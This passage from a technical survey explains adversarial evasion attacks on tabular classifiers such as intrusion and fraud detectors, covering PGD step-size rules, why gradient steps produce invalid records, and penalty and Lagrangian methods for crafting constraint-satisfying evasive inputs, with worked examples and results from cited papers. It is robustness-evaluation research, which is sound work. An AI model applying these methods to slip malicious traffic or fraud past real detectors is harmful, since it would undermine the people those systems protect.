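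Acharya and Zhang also measured drift, meaning how much the attack shifted the distribution of the classifier's outputs. Their average drift index rose from 0.103 to 0.511 as the budget grew from 0.005 to 0.1. They enforced only the limit on each feature, so their success rates don't show whether the altered inputs were valid.

### When one step beats ten

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* investigates a case in which ten PGD steps of 0.01 did less damage than a single FGSM step on phishing and network-traffic data, even though PGD is supposed to improve on FGSM. The paper then tests five step sizes, again with ten iterations and budgets up to 0.30. These are the results for a neural network on the traffic data, without validity constraints. A lower average accuracy means a stronger attack.

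| Attack | Distance the steps can cover | Average accuracy across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

Ten steps cover the largest budget only if α is at least 0.03, and PGD overtakes FGSM somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05.

Ten steps of 0.01 cover 0.10, so PGD can use all of a small budget but not a large one. The paper's explanation reverses this. It attributes the problem to clipping at small budgets and assumes that the ten steps use up a budget of 0.30. Its proposed remedy, recalculating α as ε/T for each budget, is still an improvement because it makes αT equal to the budget. The paper also describes the problem as specific to standardised tabular data, but the reach rule does not depend on the kind of data.

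A one-step attack that beats an iterative one is also a published warning sign of a misleading gradient, but the tester should compare αT with ε before blaming the model. Another quick check is to measure how far the failed inputs moved. If none came close to ε, the steps or the objective limited the attack.

### Rules for choosing the step size

An attack needs a step of at least ε/T to get from x⁰ to the edge of the box in T iterations, and a step of exactly ε/T suffices only if no gradient sign changes. A common rule, α = 2.5ε/T, leaves some slack. With ten iterations, it gives steps of ε/4, so a feature can take three steps the wrong way and still touch the edge at some point in the run. The rule also suits random starts, because steps totalling 2.5ε can cross the box from one edge to the other.

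Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, needed attacks that used their full budget, since they were studying how success on image classifiers depends on it. With some standard step sizes, the attacks never got to the edge, and the effective budget was well below ε. They derived a larger step by treating the attack as a random walk. If the directions of successive ℓ2 steps are independent, with an average of zero, the expected squared displacement after T steps is α²T. Setting this equal to ε² gives

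α = ε/√T,

which they doubled for safety. For 16 iterations, the result is a step of ε/2.

They concede that the assumption is almost certainly false. An attack that follows a gradient usually keeps moving in roughly the same direction, so it travels farther than a random walk and ε/√T tends to be too large. Their ℓ∞ version divides this step size by another factor, which grows slowly with the number of features and is about 4.36 for standard ImageNet images. Its guarantee is weaker because it is designed only to bring the feature that moves farthest to the edge of the budget, and the other features may stop well short.

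The rules diverge as the number of iterations grows:

| Rule | α when T = 10 | αT when T = 10 | α when T = 100 | αT when T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/T | 0.1ε | ε | 0.01ε | ε |
| 2.5ε/T | 0.25ε | 2.5ε | 0.025ε | 2.5ε |
| ε/4 | 0.25ε | 2.5ε | 0.25ε | 25ε |
| 2ε/√T (for ℓ2) | 0.63ε | 6.3ε | 0.2ε | 20ε |

Recent papers use different step sizes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) takes 20 steps of ε/4, which it describes as common practice, and reports that the loss levelled off before the last step. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs ten-step PGD with both ε/4 and ε/10, from five starting points for each step size, adds a one-step attack, and keeps the most damaging result.

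Once an attack can take enough steps to cover the displacement budget, extra iterations can still help by refining the search. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist such attacks, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, seven PGD steps of size 2 to 50.0%, and 20 such steps to 45.8%. FGSM already moves pixels by the full budget, so PGD gained mainly by recomputing the gradient between steps. In their plots, the loss levels off after a small number of iterations, and new starting points can then be more useful than more steps. On handwritten digits, going from 40 steps to 100 lowered a similarly trained network's accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, while 20 random starts of 40 steps each lowered it to 90.4%, with eight times the computation of the 100-step run.

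All these rules fix α for the whole run. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) identifies this as one reason PGD can overestimate robustness. Later attacks adapt the step size during the run.

### Step sizes for attacks on intrusion detection

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* that the best step size also depends on the attack. They attack an intrusion detector with universal perturbations, which add the same change to every malicious network flow. The detector reads 76 features scaled to between 0 and 1, and the ℓ2 budgets run from 0.04 to 0.15. Unlike Acharya and Zhang, they enforce domain constraints by changing only packet counts, total packet sizes and duration, and recalculating the features that depend on these, such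 as packets per second.

The attack goes through a sample of about 600 flows several times. Whenever the shared change fails to alter how the detector classifies a flow, the attack computes a direction from that flow, adds a step of length α to the shared change and projects the result back into the budget. Because one pass can include hundreds of steps, even steps of ε/20 can move the shared change to the edge of the budget.

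Here α controls how much the latest flow influences the shared change. If the shared change already has length ε and the new direction is at right angles to it, then after projection a step of ε turns the shared change by 45 degrees, and a step of ε/20 turns it by about 3 degrees. Large steps adapt quickly but can undo what earlier flows contributed.

Zhang and colleagues compared step sizes of ε, ε/5, ε/10 and ε/20 with a schedule that shrinks the step from ε/5 to ε/20 over 30 passes. Their own attack did about equally well with ε and ε/5. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers did best with ε/10, and a basic universal attack did best with the shrinking schedule.

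This matters for their main experiments, where they gave every attack a step size of ε to keep the comparison fair. That choice favored their own attack over the other two. When they reran the comparison with each attack at its best setting, the detector still missed more malicious flows under their attack than under either of the others.

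## How a gradient step breaks validity

A well-chosen step size lets an attack use its whole budget, but it doesn't make the altered input valid. The gradient sets the direction of every step, and it depends only on the model and the current input. The calculation doesn't include validity constraints, such as the rule that total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt.

The definition of the gradient conflicts with such a rule, because each entry describes a change in one feature with the others held fixed. Total debt can't change while mortgage and card debt stay the same, so its entry describes a change that no borrower could make. PGD's projection doesn't correct this, because it only brings the input back within the budget.

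### What a step does to each kind of constraint

A sign step moves features whether or not the attacker can change them. NSL-KDD, a widely used dataset of network connections, has 41 features. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) classifies 12 of them as beyond an attacker's control and another 9 as only indirectly controllable. A tester can keep immutable features fixed by setting their gradient entries to zero, but this doesn't enforce the other constraints. The attacks in that paper respect the limits on control but can still produce fractional packet counts, or byte totals that don't match the average packet length.

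Range constraints cause less trouble. A step breaks one only if the feature is close to its limit and the step pushes it past, for example when a count is already zero and the attack tries to lower it. Clipping the feature back to its limit fixes the violation.

Type constraints are more fragile, because a yes/no feature has only two valid values and a step of 0.001 makes it invalid just as a step of 0.1 does. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a review, notes that FGSM and other common attacks put non-binary values into binary traffic features. In a one-hot block, the original category is the only valid one within an ℓ∞ budget below 1.

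Whether a gradient step breaks a relation between features depends on the rule. An inequality, such as "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts", still holds after a small enough step unless the record is already at the limit. A linear equation holds after a step only if the changes cancel out.

With a non-linear equation, even a step in the right direction drifts away from the valid set. Suppose a connection has 10 packets averaging 100 bytes, for a total of 1,000 bytes. At this point, one more packet adds 100 bytes to the total, and one more byte of average size adds 10. At these rates, adding 1 packet and 10 bytes of average size would bring the total to 1,200, but the actual total is 11 × 110 = 1,210. For a step twice as large, the same rates give 1,400, but the actual total is 12 × 120 = 1,440. Doubling the step raises the error from 10 to 40, so halving a step cuts this kind of error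 to a quarter.

*A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024) uses a similar list of faults for altered network records. The list splits types into binary values and category membership, and has no entry for immutability.

### A worked example

Suppose a fraud detector reads two whole numbers, the card payments a and the bank transfers b that an account made in a week. The attacker can change the mix, but a + b must stay constant. The score is

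g = 3a + 4b + c,

where c is a constant, −24.1, and the detector flags any account that scores zero or more. An account with a = 3 and b = 4 scores 0.9.

The gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the shortest step to the boundary has length 0.9/5 = 0.18. This step gives a = 2.892 and b = 3.856. Neither is a whole number, and the sum has dropped from 7 to 6.748. Rounding both values gives the original account again.

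To keep the sum, the attacker has to raise one feature by t and lower the other by t. Raising a and lowering b changes the score by 3t − 4t = −t. The distance moved is t√2, so the score falls by only 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 per unit of distance, compared with 5 along the gradient. Reaching the boundary takes a distance of 0.9/0.707 ≈ 1.27. If the features must also be whole numbers, the smallest change that works is (+1, −1), which gives a score of −0.1.

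| Rules enforced | Shortest change | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.108, −0.144) | 0.18 |
| Whole numbers | (−1, 0) or (0, −1) | 1 |
| Constant sum | (+0.9, −0.9) | 1.27 |
| Both | (+1, −1) | 1.41 |

(The first and third changes only reach the boundary, so an actual flip needs slightly more.)

With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can flip the label, but only with invalid changes. With a budget of 1.3, some changes flip the label and keep the sum the same, but none of them consists of whole numbers.

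### The angle rule

In the example, keeping the sum constant makes the shortest change that flips the classification about seven times as long, and this factor depends on a single angle. Let g(x) = w·x + c be any linear score, let x⁰ be an original input with score m > 0, and let the constraints be linear equations that x⁰ satisfies. A change δ is allowed if x⁰ + δ still satisfies every equation. The allowed changes form a linear subspace S, which in the example is the line on which a rises as b falls.

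Split the gradient w into a part w_S that lies in S and a part at right angles to S. The second part has no effect on allowed changes, so w·δ = w_S·δ for each of them. The score therefore falls fastest when δ points directly against w_S, at a rate of ‖w_S‖ per unit of distance. The shortest valid flip has length m/‖w_S‖, and the shortest flip without constraints has length m/‖w‖. If θ is the angle between the gradient and S, then ‖w_S‖ = ‖w‖ cos θ, and so

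shortest valid flip = shortest flip / cos θ.

In the example, w_S = (−0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.707. The cosine is 0.707/5 ≈ 0.141 and θ is about 82°, so the valid flip is 7.07 times as long as the unconstrained one. If both weights were 3, the cosine would be zero, and no change that kept the sum could alter the score.

In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) investigate why attacks confined to a few directions succeed so often, and prove a related result for convex scores, which include linear ones. If cos θ never exceeds κ, the share of inputs that a confined attack with budget ε flips is at most the share whose margin (the score divided by the length of its gradient) is κε or less. The constraint in effect reduces the budget from ε to κε.

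They also show that for a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, the cosine is typically about √(k/d). Ten random linear equations on 100 features would leave a cosine of about 0.95 and lengthen the shortest change that flips the prediction by only 5%. The rule in the example lengthens it far more because the rule blocks almost exactly the gradient's direction.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, derive a more general condition for paraphrases of text. An attacker can flip the label if the budget times the score's sensitivity along the allowed directions exceeds the margin. For the account, a budget of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.707 ≈ 0.35, well below the margin of 0.9. The condition is exact for a linear approximation of the model, and for the model itself they add an error term that shrinks with the square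 of the budget. In a neural network, θ also varies from point to point, so an attack that moves along the constraint may reach a point where progress is easier.

### What projection leaves of a raw step

Suppose an attack takes ordinary gradient steps and projects the result back onto the constraint after each one. A raw step of length α lowers a linear score by α‖w‖. Projection keeps only the part of the step that lies in S, which has length α cos θ. Along that part, the score falls at a rate of ‖w‖ cos θ. The projected step therefore lowers the score by

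α‖w‖ cos²θ,

or cos²θ times the effect of the raw step. One factor of cos θ comes from the shortened step and the other from the gentler slope.

In the example, cos²θ is 0.02. A raw step of 0.1 would lower the score by 0.5, but after projection the score falls by only 0.01. Removing the margin of 0.9 therefore takes raw steps with a total length of 9, although the account ends up only 1.27 from where it started.

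This also changes the reach rule. After T projected steps, the input has moved at most αT cos θ, so αT must be at least ε/cos θ to cover the budget. For example, a budget of ε = 2 is large enough for the valid flip, and the common step size of α = 2.5ε/T gives a total path length of 5 before projection. After projection, the account moves only 0.71 and the score falls by 0.5, so the attack fails even though a solution exists within the budget.

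Sign steps do even worse here. Both gradient entries are positive, so each step lowers a and b by the same amount. Projection onto the constant sum then cancels the step, and the attack never leaves its starting point. Projecting the gradient onto S before taking the sign gives the direction (+1, −1), and the attack succeeds.

### Why gradients tend to point off the data

Constraints on real data are related to the classifier's score, because the classifier has normally been trained only on records that obey them. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) works out the consequences for a network with one hidden layer. Training changes each hidden neuron's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. If every training input satisfies the same linear relations, so do these additions. The part of the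 weights at right angles to the data therefore keeps its random starting values, which appear in the gradient.

For d features, ℓ independent linear relations and m hidden neurons, k of them active, the off-data part of the gradient has length at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the neurons are active and there are half as many relations as features, the bound is about 0.35. The guarantee is nearly empty for a single relation, where the probability is only 6%, but with 50 relations it is 96%. Melamed and colleagues also prove that small off-data changes can flip the label, though that proof needs many more relations than hidden neurons. Smaller starting weights or ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, make the network less sensitive in these directions.

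*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. A well-trained model has a loss close to zero on all realistic inputs, so moving among them hardly changes the loss. The gradient of the loss must therefore point away from the data, roughly at a right angle.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) measured that angle on a synthetic dataset called Circles. When there were 10 directions perpendicular to the data, 97% of FGSM's changes were within 10° of perpendicular. If the gradient of a linear score were that close to perpendicular, θ would be at least 80°, and a flip that stayed on the data would be at least 5.8 times as long as one that could leave it.

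However, these findings concern the region that the data occupy, which can be smaller than the valid set. An unusual loan application may resemble nothing in the training data and still be valid. The argument applies to validity mainly where a rule, such as an equation between features, confines the data.

### Invalid network records

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often standard attacks produce invalid records on NSL-KDD. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers and ran seven attacks on it, altering only malicious records. Their filter rounded binary features to whole numbers, then discarded any record with more than one protocol, or with a service or status flag that did not fit its protocol.

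Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, depending on the attack. When Grini and colleagues removed the invalid records, severity, their percentage measure of an attack's success, fell by between 52.49% and 99.84% for most attacks. Their filter didn't check relations between numerical features, such as packets and bytes, so the share of invalid records may be higher.

They also tested the altered records on classifiers other than the one they had attacked. These are the severities for an SVM and a convolutional neural network (CNN):

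| Attack | SVM, before filter | SVM, after | CNN, before filter | CNN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.80 | 1.70 | 54.38 | 0.16 |
| BIM | 51.84 | 1.70 | 54.69 | 0.16 |
| FGSM | 36.09 | 1.61 | 23.19 | 0.07 |
| DeepFool | 26.36 | 1.70 | 41.32 | 0.08 |
| C&W | 35.84 | 25.55 | 8.53 | 1.92 |
| JSMA | 36.32 | 25.55 | 23.83 | 9.98 |

BIM is an iterative version of FGSM, much like PGD without the random start. BIM and PGD looked strongest before filtering but were far behind JSMA and C&W afterwards, so a tester who ranked attacks by raw success would have picked the wrong ones.

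Against a nearest-neighbour classifier, JSMA's severity rose after filtering, from 35.39 to 44.13. Discarding records can't raise a success rate calculated over all attacked inputs, so either the severities after filtering cover only the remaining records, or rounding changed some labels. In the first case, the valid success rates would be lower than the severities in the table.

The number of valid records also depended on the model attacked. Attacks on the plain neural network produced the most, while PGD, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool produced none against a CNN. Grini and colleagues take this as a sign that complex models are more robust. The failure could equally be due to a weakness in these four attacks, as it was with the unconstrained attack that Zeng and colleagues ran on loan data.

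### Few changes and small changes

JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, alters only the few features that influence the label most, while PGD, FGSM and BIM alter every feature. A validity rule that involves only unaltered features still holds after the attack, so an attack that alters fewer features has fewer chances to break a rule.

The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and it had the lowest share of invalid records. Small changes are less likely to push a feature out of its range or break an inequality. The rounding in Grini and colleagues' filter also removes small changes to binary features. For example, a feature that has drifted from 0 to 0.2 returns to 0, but without rounding it would have made the record invalid.

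Neither small nor sparse changes guarantee validity. DeepFool also aims for small changes, yet its severity collapsed along with PGD's. In the account example, the smallest flip breaks both rules. Lowering b by 1 flips the label by changing a single feature, but it breaks the constant sum, which can only be preserved by changing at least two features together. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* also denies that realism depends on how sparse an attack's changes are. Its example is Square Attack, a black-box method that alters random patches of the input and is no better than FGSM at preserving relations between features.

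The share of valid records can also make an attack that does nothing look good, since an unaltered record is valid. When Silva and colleagues ran the ZOO attack on an intrusion detector, the distance between the original records and the attack's output was zero, and no predictions changed.

### One connection in eight states

The same experiments by Silva and colleagues include a much more extreme case of broken types. The detector, a CatBoost decision-tree model, used four features of each connection: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. It classified 99.3% of 1,000 test records correctly. A tree model has no useful gradient, so the experiments used black-box attacks, including HopSkipJump, which needs only the predicted labels.

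A search that ignores validity constraints can break them without using a gradient. Unconstrained HopSkipJump changed the prediction for 81.8% of the records, but it left values as high as 247,739 in the one-hot columns for the connection state. Each of these columns averaged more than 700, and a typical record had non-zero entries for at least eight states. The attack probably treated every column as if it were on the same scale as the byte counts.

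Silva and colleagues then added a final step to the attack that rounded the byte count and kept only the column with the highest value in each category. The share of changed predictions fell to 42.9%. After their tool AURORA discounted implausible records, the share was 0.12% for the unconstrained attack and still 42.9% for the constrained one.

The detector was still vulnerable to A2PM, an attack suited to tabular data, which changed 89.2% of the predictions with plausible records. The detector's worst-case AURORA robustness score, out of 100, was 73 when tested with the unconstrained attacks, but only 13 with the constrained ones and A2PM.

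### No valid record from plain PGD

In the same 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues also ran PGD on 4,000 loan applications with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2. It flipped 22.2% of the labels but, as on the botnet data, produced no valid records. Their version of PGD computed the gradient only over features that the attacker could change, so immutability alone can't explain the result. More iterations didn't help, nor did the other budgets they tried on the loan data, from 0.025 to 0.4.

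They also gave PGD's output to a solver, which searched for a nearby record that satisfied the constraints. On the botnet data the solver always found one, but the classifier labelled all of them correctly. On the loan data the solver found a valid record within the budget for only 2.43% of the applications, and none of these changed the classifier's label either.

Valid changes that flipped the label did exist within the budget. A genetic search called MoEvA2 found them for 97.48% of the loan applications and all of the botnet records. It starts from copies of the original record and optimizes for flipping the label, staying close to the original and satisfying the constraints at the same time. Simonetto and colleagues concluded that a gradient attack has to take the constraints into account while it computes the change.

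## Penalising constraint violations in the attack's objective

Constrained PGD, or C-PGD, makes the constraints part of what the attack optimises. Simonetto and colleagues proposed it in 2021, after plain PGD had failed to produce a single valid record. They give each constraint a penalty, a number that is zero when the input satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. The attack looks for the change δ that maximises

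ℓ(x + δ, y) − Σⱼ penaltyⱼ(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ℓ is the classification loss. The iterations are otherwise those of PGD with sign steps.

### From rules to penalties

The same translation works for any dataset, so a tester only has to write down the rules:

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A ≤ B | max(0, A − B) | 12 open accounts out of 10 in total: 2 |
| A < B | max(0, A − B + τ), with τ tiny | A and B are equal: τ |
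| A = B | ∣A − B∣ | Total debt of 900, parts adding up to 800: 100 |
| A is one of c₁, …, cₖ | the smallest ∣A − cᵢ∣ | A 40-month term when lenders offer only 36 or 60: 4 |
| P and Q | the sum of their penalties | Account rule and debt rule: 102 |
| P or Q | the smaller of their penalties | Account rule or debt rule: 2 |

C-PGD includes only the convex penalties in its gradient, because the full problem is generally non-convex and Simonetto and colleagues wanted a tractable one. Gradient descent on a convex penalty leads to the valid set from any starting point. The penalty for the loan term isn't convex, since it peaks at 48 months. Descent from 47 months leads to 36, even if only a 60-month loan would change the classifier's decision. A repair function handles the constraints left out of the gradient. The restriction makes the penalties convex, but the loss of a neural network remains non-convex.

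### The instalment formula as a penalty

The instalment rule for the Lending Club loans is an equality, so its penalty is

|I − L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)|.

The earlier loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months had an instalment of 332.14. If the attack raises the loan to 10,500 and leaves the instalment unchanged, the formula requires 348.75, so the penalty is 16.61. The attack can remove the penalty by adding 16.61 to the instalment or by taking 500 off the loan.

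This penalty is convex when the rate and term are fixed, but not when they can vary, because the average of two valid loans may be invalid. For example, a loan of 20,000 at 2% a month has an instalment of 784.66. Averaging it with the first loan gives 15,000 at 1.5% with an instalment of 558.40, but the formula gives an instalment of 542.29 for that amount and rate.

### How the two gradients compete

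The original input satisfies every constraint, so all penalties start at zero. Software normally takes the slope of |A − B| to be zero when A equals B, so C-PGD takes the same first step as plain PGD. The penalties affect its steps only after the attack has violated a constraint.

How hard they should push depends on their weight. To see this, keep the rate and term fixed, and measure the loan amount l in units of 10,000 and the instalment i in units of 332.14. Both start at 1, and the instalment formula becomes l = i. An invented classifier predicts default when the score 3i − 2l − 0.94 is positive. The loan starts at 0.06, and the attack minimises

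3i − 2l − 0.94 + w|l − i|,

where w is the penalty weight. Whenever l is larger than i, the gradient entries are w − 2 for the loan amount and 3 − w for the instalment. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, ten sign steps of 0.01 give these results:

| Weight w | Loan amount | Instalment | Instalment required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 298.93 | 365.36 | −0.44 |
| 2.5 | 9,200 | 298.93 | 305.57 | −0.08 |
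| 10 | 10,000 | 332.14 | 332.14 | 0.06 |

At a weight of 1, the classifier's gradient outweighs the penalty's for both features, so the loan grows, the instalment shrinks, and the label flips on an impossible record. At a weight of 10, the penalty's gradient is the larger for both features. Every second step undoes the one before, and the attack ends where it began. The two features fall together, which preserves the formula, only at weights between 2 and 3. Even then, the error from the first step remains. None of the three runs reaches a loan of 9,000 with an instalment of 298.93, although that record satisfies the formula, scores −0.04 and lies within the budget.

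In theory, a large weight should do no harm. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) describes the exact penalty method, which uses the same two penalties, |A − B| and max(0, A − B), and sets the weight above the largest Lagrange multiplier. A constraint's multiplier is the rate at which the objective would improve if the constraint were loosened slightly. Here the multiplier is 2, and for every larger weight the valid loan of 9,000 is the best point in the box. However, sign steps can't reach that point with a weight of 10. Steps of fixed ℓ2 length do move towards it, but slowly. At a weight of 100, only about 0.5% of each step's length goes in the valid direction, and the rest goes back and forth across the constraint.

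### Steps that jump over an equality

A sign step has the same length however small the violation is. Take the loan of 10,500 whose instalment is 16.61 too low, and let the attack correct only the instalment, with the penalty in control:

| Step size | Final error alternates between |
|---|---|
| 10 | −6.61 and +3.39 |
| 1 | −0.61 and +0.39 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 and +0.09 |

The instalment ends within one step of the correct value but rarely exactly on it. When several features move at once, the error can exceed one step. In the run with a weight of 2.5, the first step moved the loan and the instalment apart by two step sizes, or 6.64, and they stayed that far apart.

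A large final step therefore reduces validity. Keeping the error in that run below 0.01 would require a step size of about 0.000015, and covering the budget would then take more than 6,600 iterations. Steps that start large and shrink, as C-PGD's do, need fewer iterations. Inequality constraints are easier to satisfy because the attack can end well inside the permitted region.

### Valid records and flipped labels

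Simonetto and colleagues counted separately how often each attack met the constraints within the budget, how often it flipped the label, and how often it did both:

| Data | Attack | Valid | Label flips | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet traffic | C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |

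On the loan data, the penalties made most records valid and barely reduced the number of flipped labels. But only about 45% of the records whose labels flipped were valid, compared with 66% of those whose labels did not.

Doubling C-PGD's iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 raised its valid success rate only from 9.85% to 10.75%, and the rate levelled off at a displacement budget of 0.1, half the budget used in the table. The genetic search MoEvA2 had succeeded on nearly all of the same loans, so C-PGD was missing most of the valid adversarial examples.

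The botnet result is worse, because the penalties removed most of the flips without making any record valid. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the number of constraints. Each of the 360 adds its own term to the gradient, and these terms can point in different or even opposite directions. Satisfying all the constraints at once is also hard. If each held independently for 99% of records, all 360 would hold for fewer than 3%.

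C-PGD did no better in the group's 2024 experiments, where Simonetto and colleagues allowed it only ten iterations. On the loan data, it didn't lower the accuracy of any of the five networks they attacked. Its largest effect was on phishing addresses, where it reduced one network's accuracy from 93.4% to 88.5%.

### Choosing the weight

C-PGD adds up the penalties, giving each a weight of 1. The effect of this weight depends on the units. Measuring debt in cents instead of dollars multiplies its penalty, and the slope of that penalty, by 100. Scaling the features helps, but the right weight also depends on how steep the classifier's loss is at the input.

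Minimum-norm attacks on images have the same difficulty when they turn the misclassification requirement into a penalty. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that the best penalty weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models. These attacks therefore usually search for a good weight, which takes many extra iterations.

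*Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off between constraint satisfaction and accuracy when training a network, rather than attacking one. The network was trained to classify handwritten digits while keeping the error of each reconstructed image below a limit. Raising the initial penalty weight from 10 to 100 increased the share of training images within the limit from 51.9% to 77.7%, but lowered training accuracy from 98.4% to 97.1%.

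They also compared penalties proportional to the violation with squared ones. A squared penalty, (w/2)v² for a violation v, has slope wv, which approaches zero as v does. If the main objective favours violating the constraint with slope m, the two slopes balance at v = m/w, so some violation always remains. With squared penalties, many images ended just over the limit. The best squared-penalty run met the limit for 64.6% of training images, while a run with proportional penalties reached 72.7% and was also more accurate. In an attack, even a tiny violation can make a record invalid.

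Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed weights for requirements that a model must meet. They criticise weighted sums that include the constraint function itself, because these still reward satisfying a constraint by a wide margin. They explicitly exempt penalties on violations, such as C-PGD's. However, they also object that a weight has no meaning on its own and that finding a good one takes trial and error, which is true of C-PGD as well. They illustrate the alternative with Lagrangian methods, which raise a constraint's weight while it is violated and lower it when the constraint is satisfied by a margin.

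### Multipliers that rise with the violation

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) base an attack on this idea in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*. Their main algorithm, CAPX, computes a universal perturbation, and a variant, CAPx, computes a separate perturbation for each input. Both look for the smallest perturbation in ℓ2 norm that satisfies the constraints and flips the label. The label flip is also a constraint with its own weight, so neither evasion nor validity has a fixed priority over the other.

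Each constraint has the form gⱼ(x + δ) ≤ bⱼ, so an equality needs two, one in each direction. Let vⱼ = gⱼ(x + δ) − bⱼ, which is positive when the altered input breaks the constraint. The augmented Lagrangian method adds two terms per constraint to the objective:

λⱼvⱼ + (ρⱼ/2)vⱼ².

Here λⱼ is the multiplier and ρⱼ the penalty parameter. (When a constraint has enough slack, these terms stop affecting the gradient.) Every multiplier starts near zero and every penalty parameter at 1. One iteration of CAPX works as follows:

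1. Move δ one gradient step down the objective.
2. Replace each λⱼ with max(0, λⱼ + ρⱼvⱼ).
3. After every r iterations, multiply ρⱼ by a factor τ > 1 for each constraint that is still violated, up to a cap such as 10,000.

At the end, the algorithm returns the change with the highest valid success rate of the whole run.

If a constraint stays violated by 0.05 and ρⱼ is 1, its multiplier grows by 0.05 per iteration and reaches 3 after 60 iterations. With ρⱼ at 10, it would take six. The multiplier keeps growing until the constraint's push matches the classifier's pull, so there is no need to guess the right weight in advance. The multiplier also solves the problem with squared penalties, because the balance is now at v = (m − λ)/ρ, which is zero once λ equals m, so ρ doesn't have to become very large.

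Multipliers can also rise too fast. In the image attack by Rony and colleagues, updating the multiplier at every iteration made it spike, which destabilised the search. They replaced each new value with a moving average that gave 90% of the weight to the previous average. On one handwritten digit, this reduced the length of the final change from 2.13 to 1.71. Nishad and colleagues instead limit how often the penalty parameters grow and how large they get. Their pseudocode for CAPx mistakenly takes the larger of the cap and the new value, while CAPX takes the smaller. A literal implementation of CAPx would therefore send every penalty parameter to the cap at the first update.

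### Tests on loans, networks and water plants

Nishad and colleagues tested their attacks on neural networks for five datasets: the Lending Club loans, general network traffic, traffic from medical devices, and sensor readings from a water-treatment and a water-distribution testbed. The ℓ2 budget was 0.4. They compared CAPX with ConAML, an earlier universal attack that handles only linear constraints, and CAPx with MoEvA2 and plain PGD. These are the valid success rates, with 300 iterations for the attacks on individual inputs:

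| Data | CAPX, universal | ConAML, universal | CAPx | MoEvA2 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 2.9% | 0% | 45.2% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Network traffic | 58.3% | 10.3% | 83.8% | 63.4% | 2.2% |
| Medical devices | 75.4% | 35.1% | 97.8% | 95.2% | 12.6% |
| Water treatment | 49.6% | 10.7% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 32.8% |
| Water distribution | 12.2% | 1.1% | 25.6% | 3.8% | 1.0% |

The universal attacks were fitted to 400 inputs and tested on 3,000 new ones. They started from normal samples, so a success on the traffic data is a false alarm rather than a missed intrusion. The instalment formula may help explain the universal attacks' low score on the loan data. Adding 500 to every loan requires a different increase in the instalment for each combination of rate and term, which a single shared change can't provide.

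MoEvA2 roughly matches or outperforms CAPx when it has more computation. With 625 iterations and a population ten times as large, it reached 69.4% on the loan dataset, while CAPx reached 56.6% with the same number of iterations. On the other four datasets, the two attacks were within about a point of each other. Each MoEvA2 iteration took 6 to 108 times as long as a CAPx iteration, so speed is the gradient attack's clearest advantage.

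The water results rest on a weak test of validity. Nishad and colleagues had no written rules for these plants, so they learned a constraint from normal readings. They found weighted sums of the sensor readings that are about zero on normal data, added these sums together, and required the total to stay below its average plus one standard deviation. An altered reading can push two of the sums away from zero in opposite directions and still pass, because the changes cancel. Plain PGD ignores constraints, yet a third of its attacks on the water-treatment data counted as valid successes.

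Nishad and colleagues don't report violations separately, so a failed attack may have left the label unchanged or broken a constraint. They also don't compare CAPx with C-PGD. CAPx's 45.2% on the loan data is far above C-PGD's 9.85%, but CAPx had twice the budget and attacked a different network, so the rising multipliers may account for only part of the gap. They didn't test CAPx on the botnet data, where C-PGD had failed under 360 constraints. On the medical-device and water data, they kept every penalty parameter at 1, so only the multipliers adapted.

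## Returning to the valid set by projection and repair

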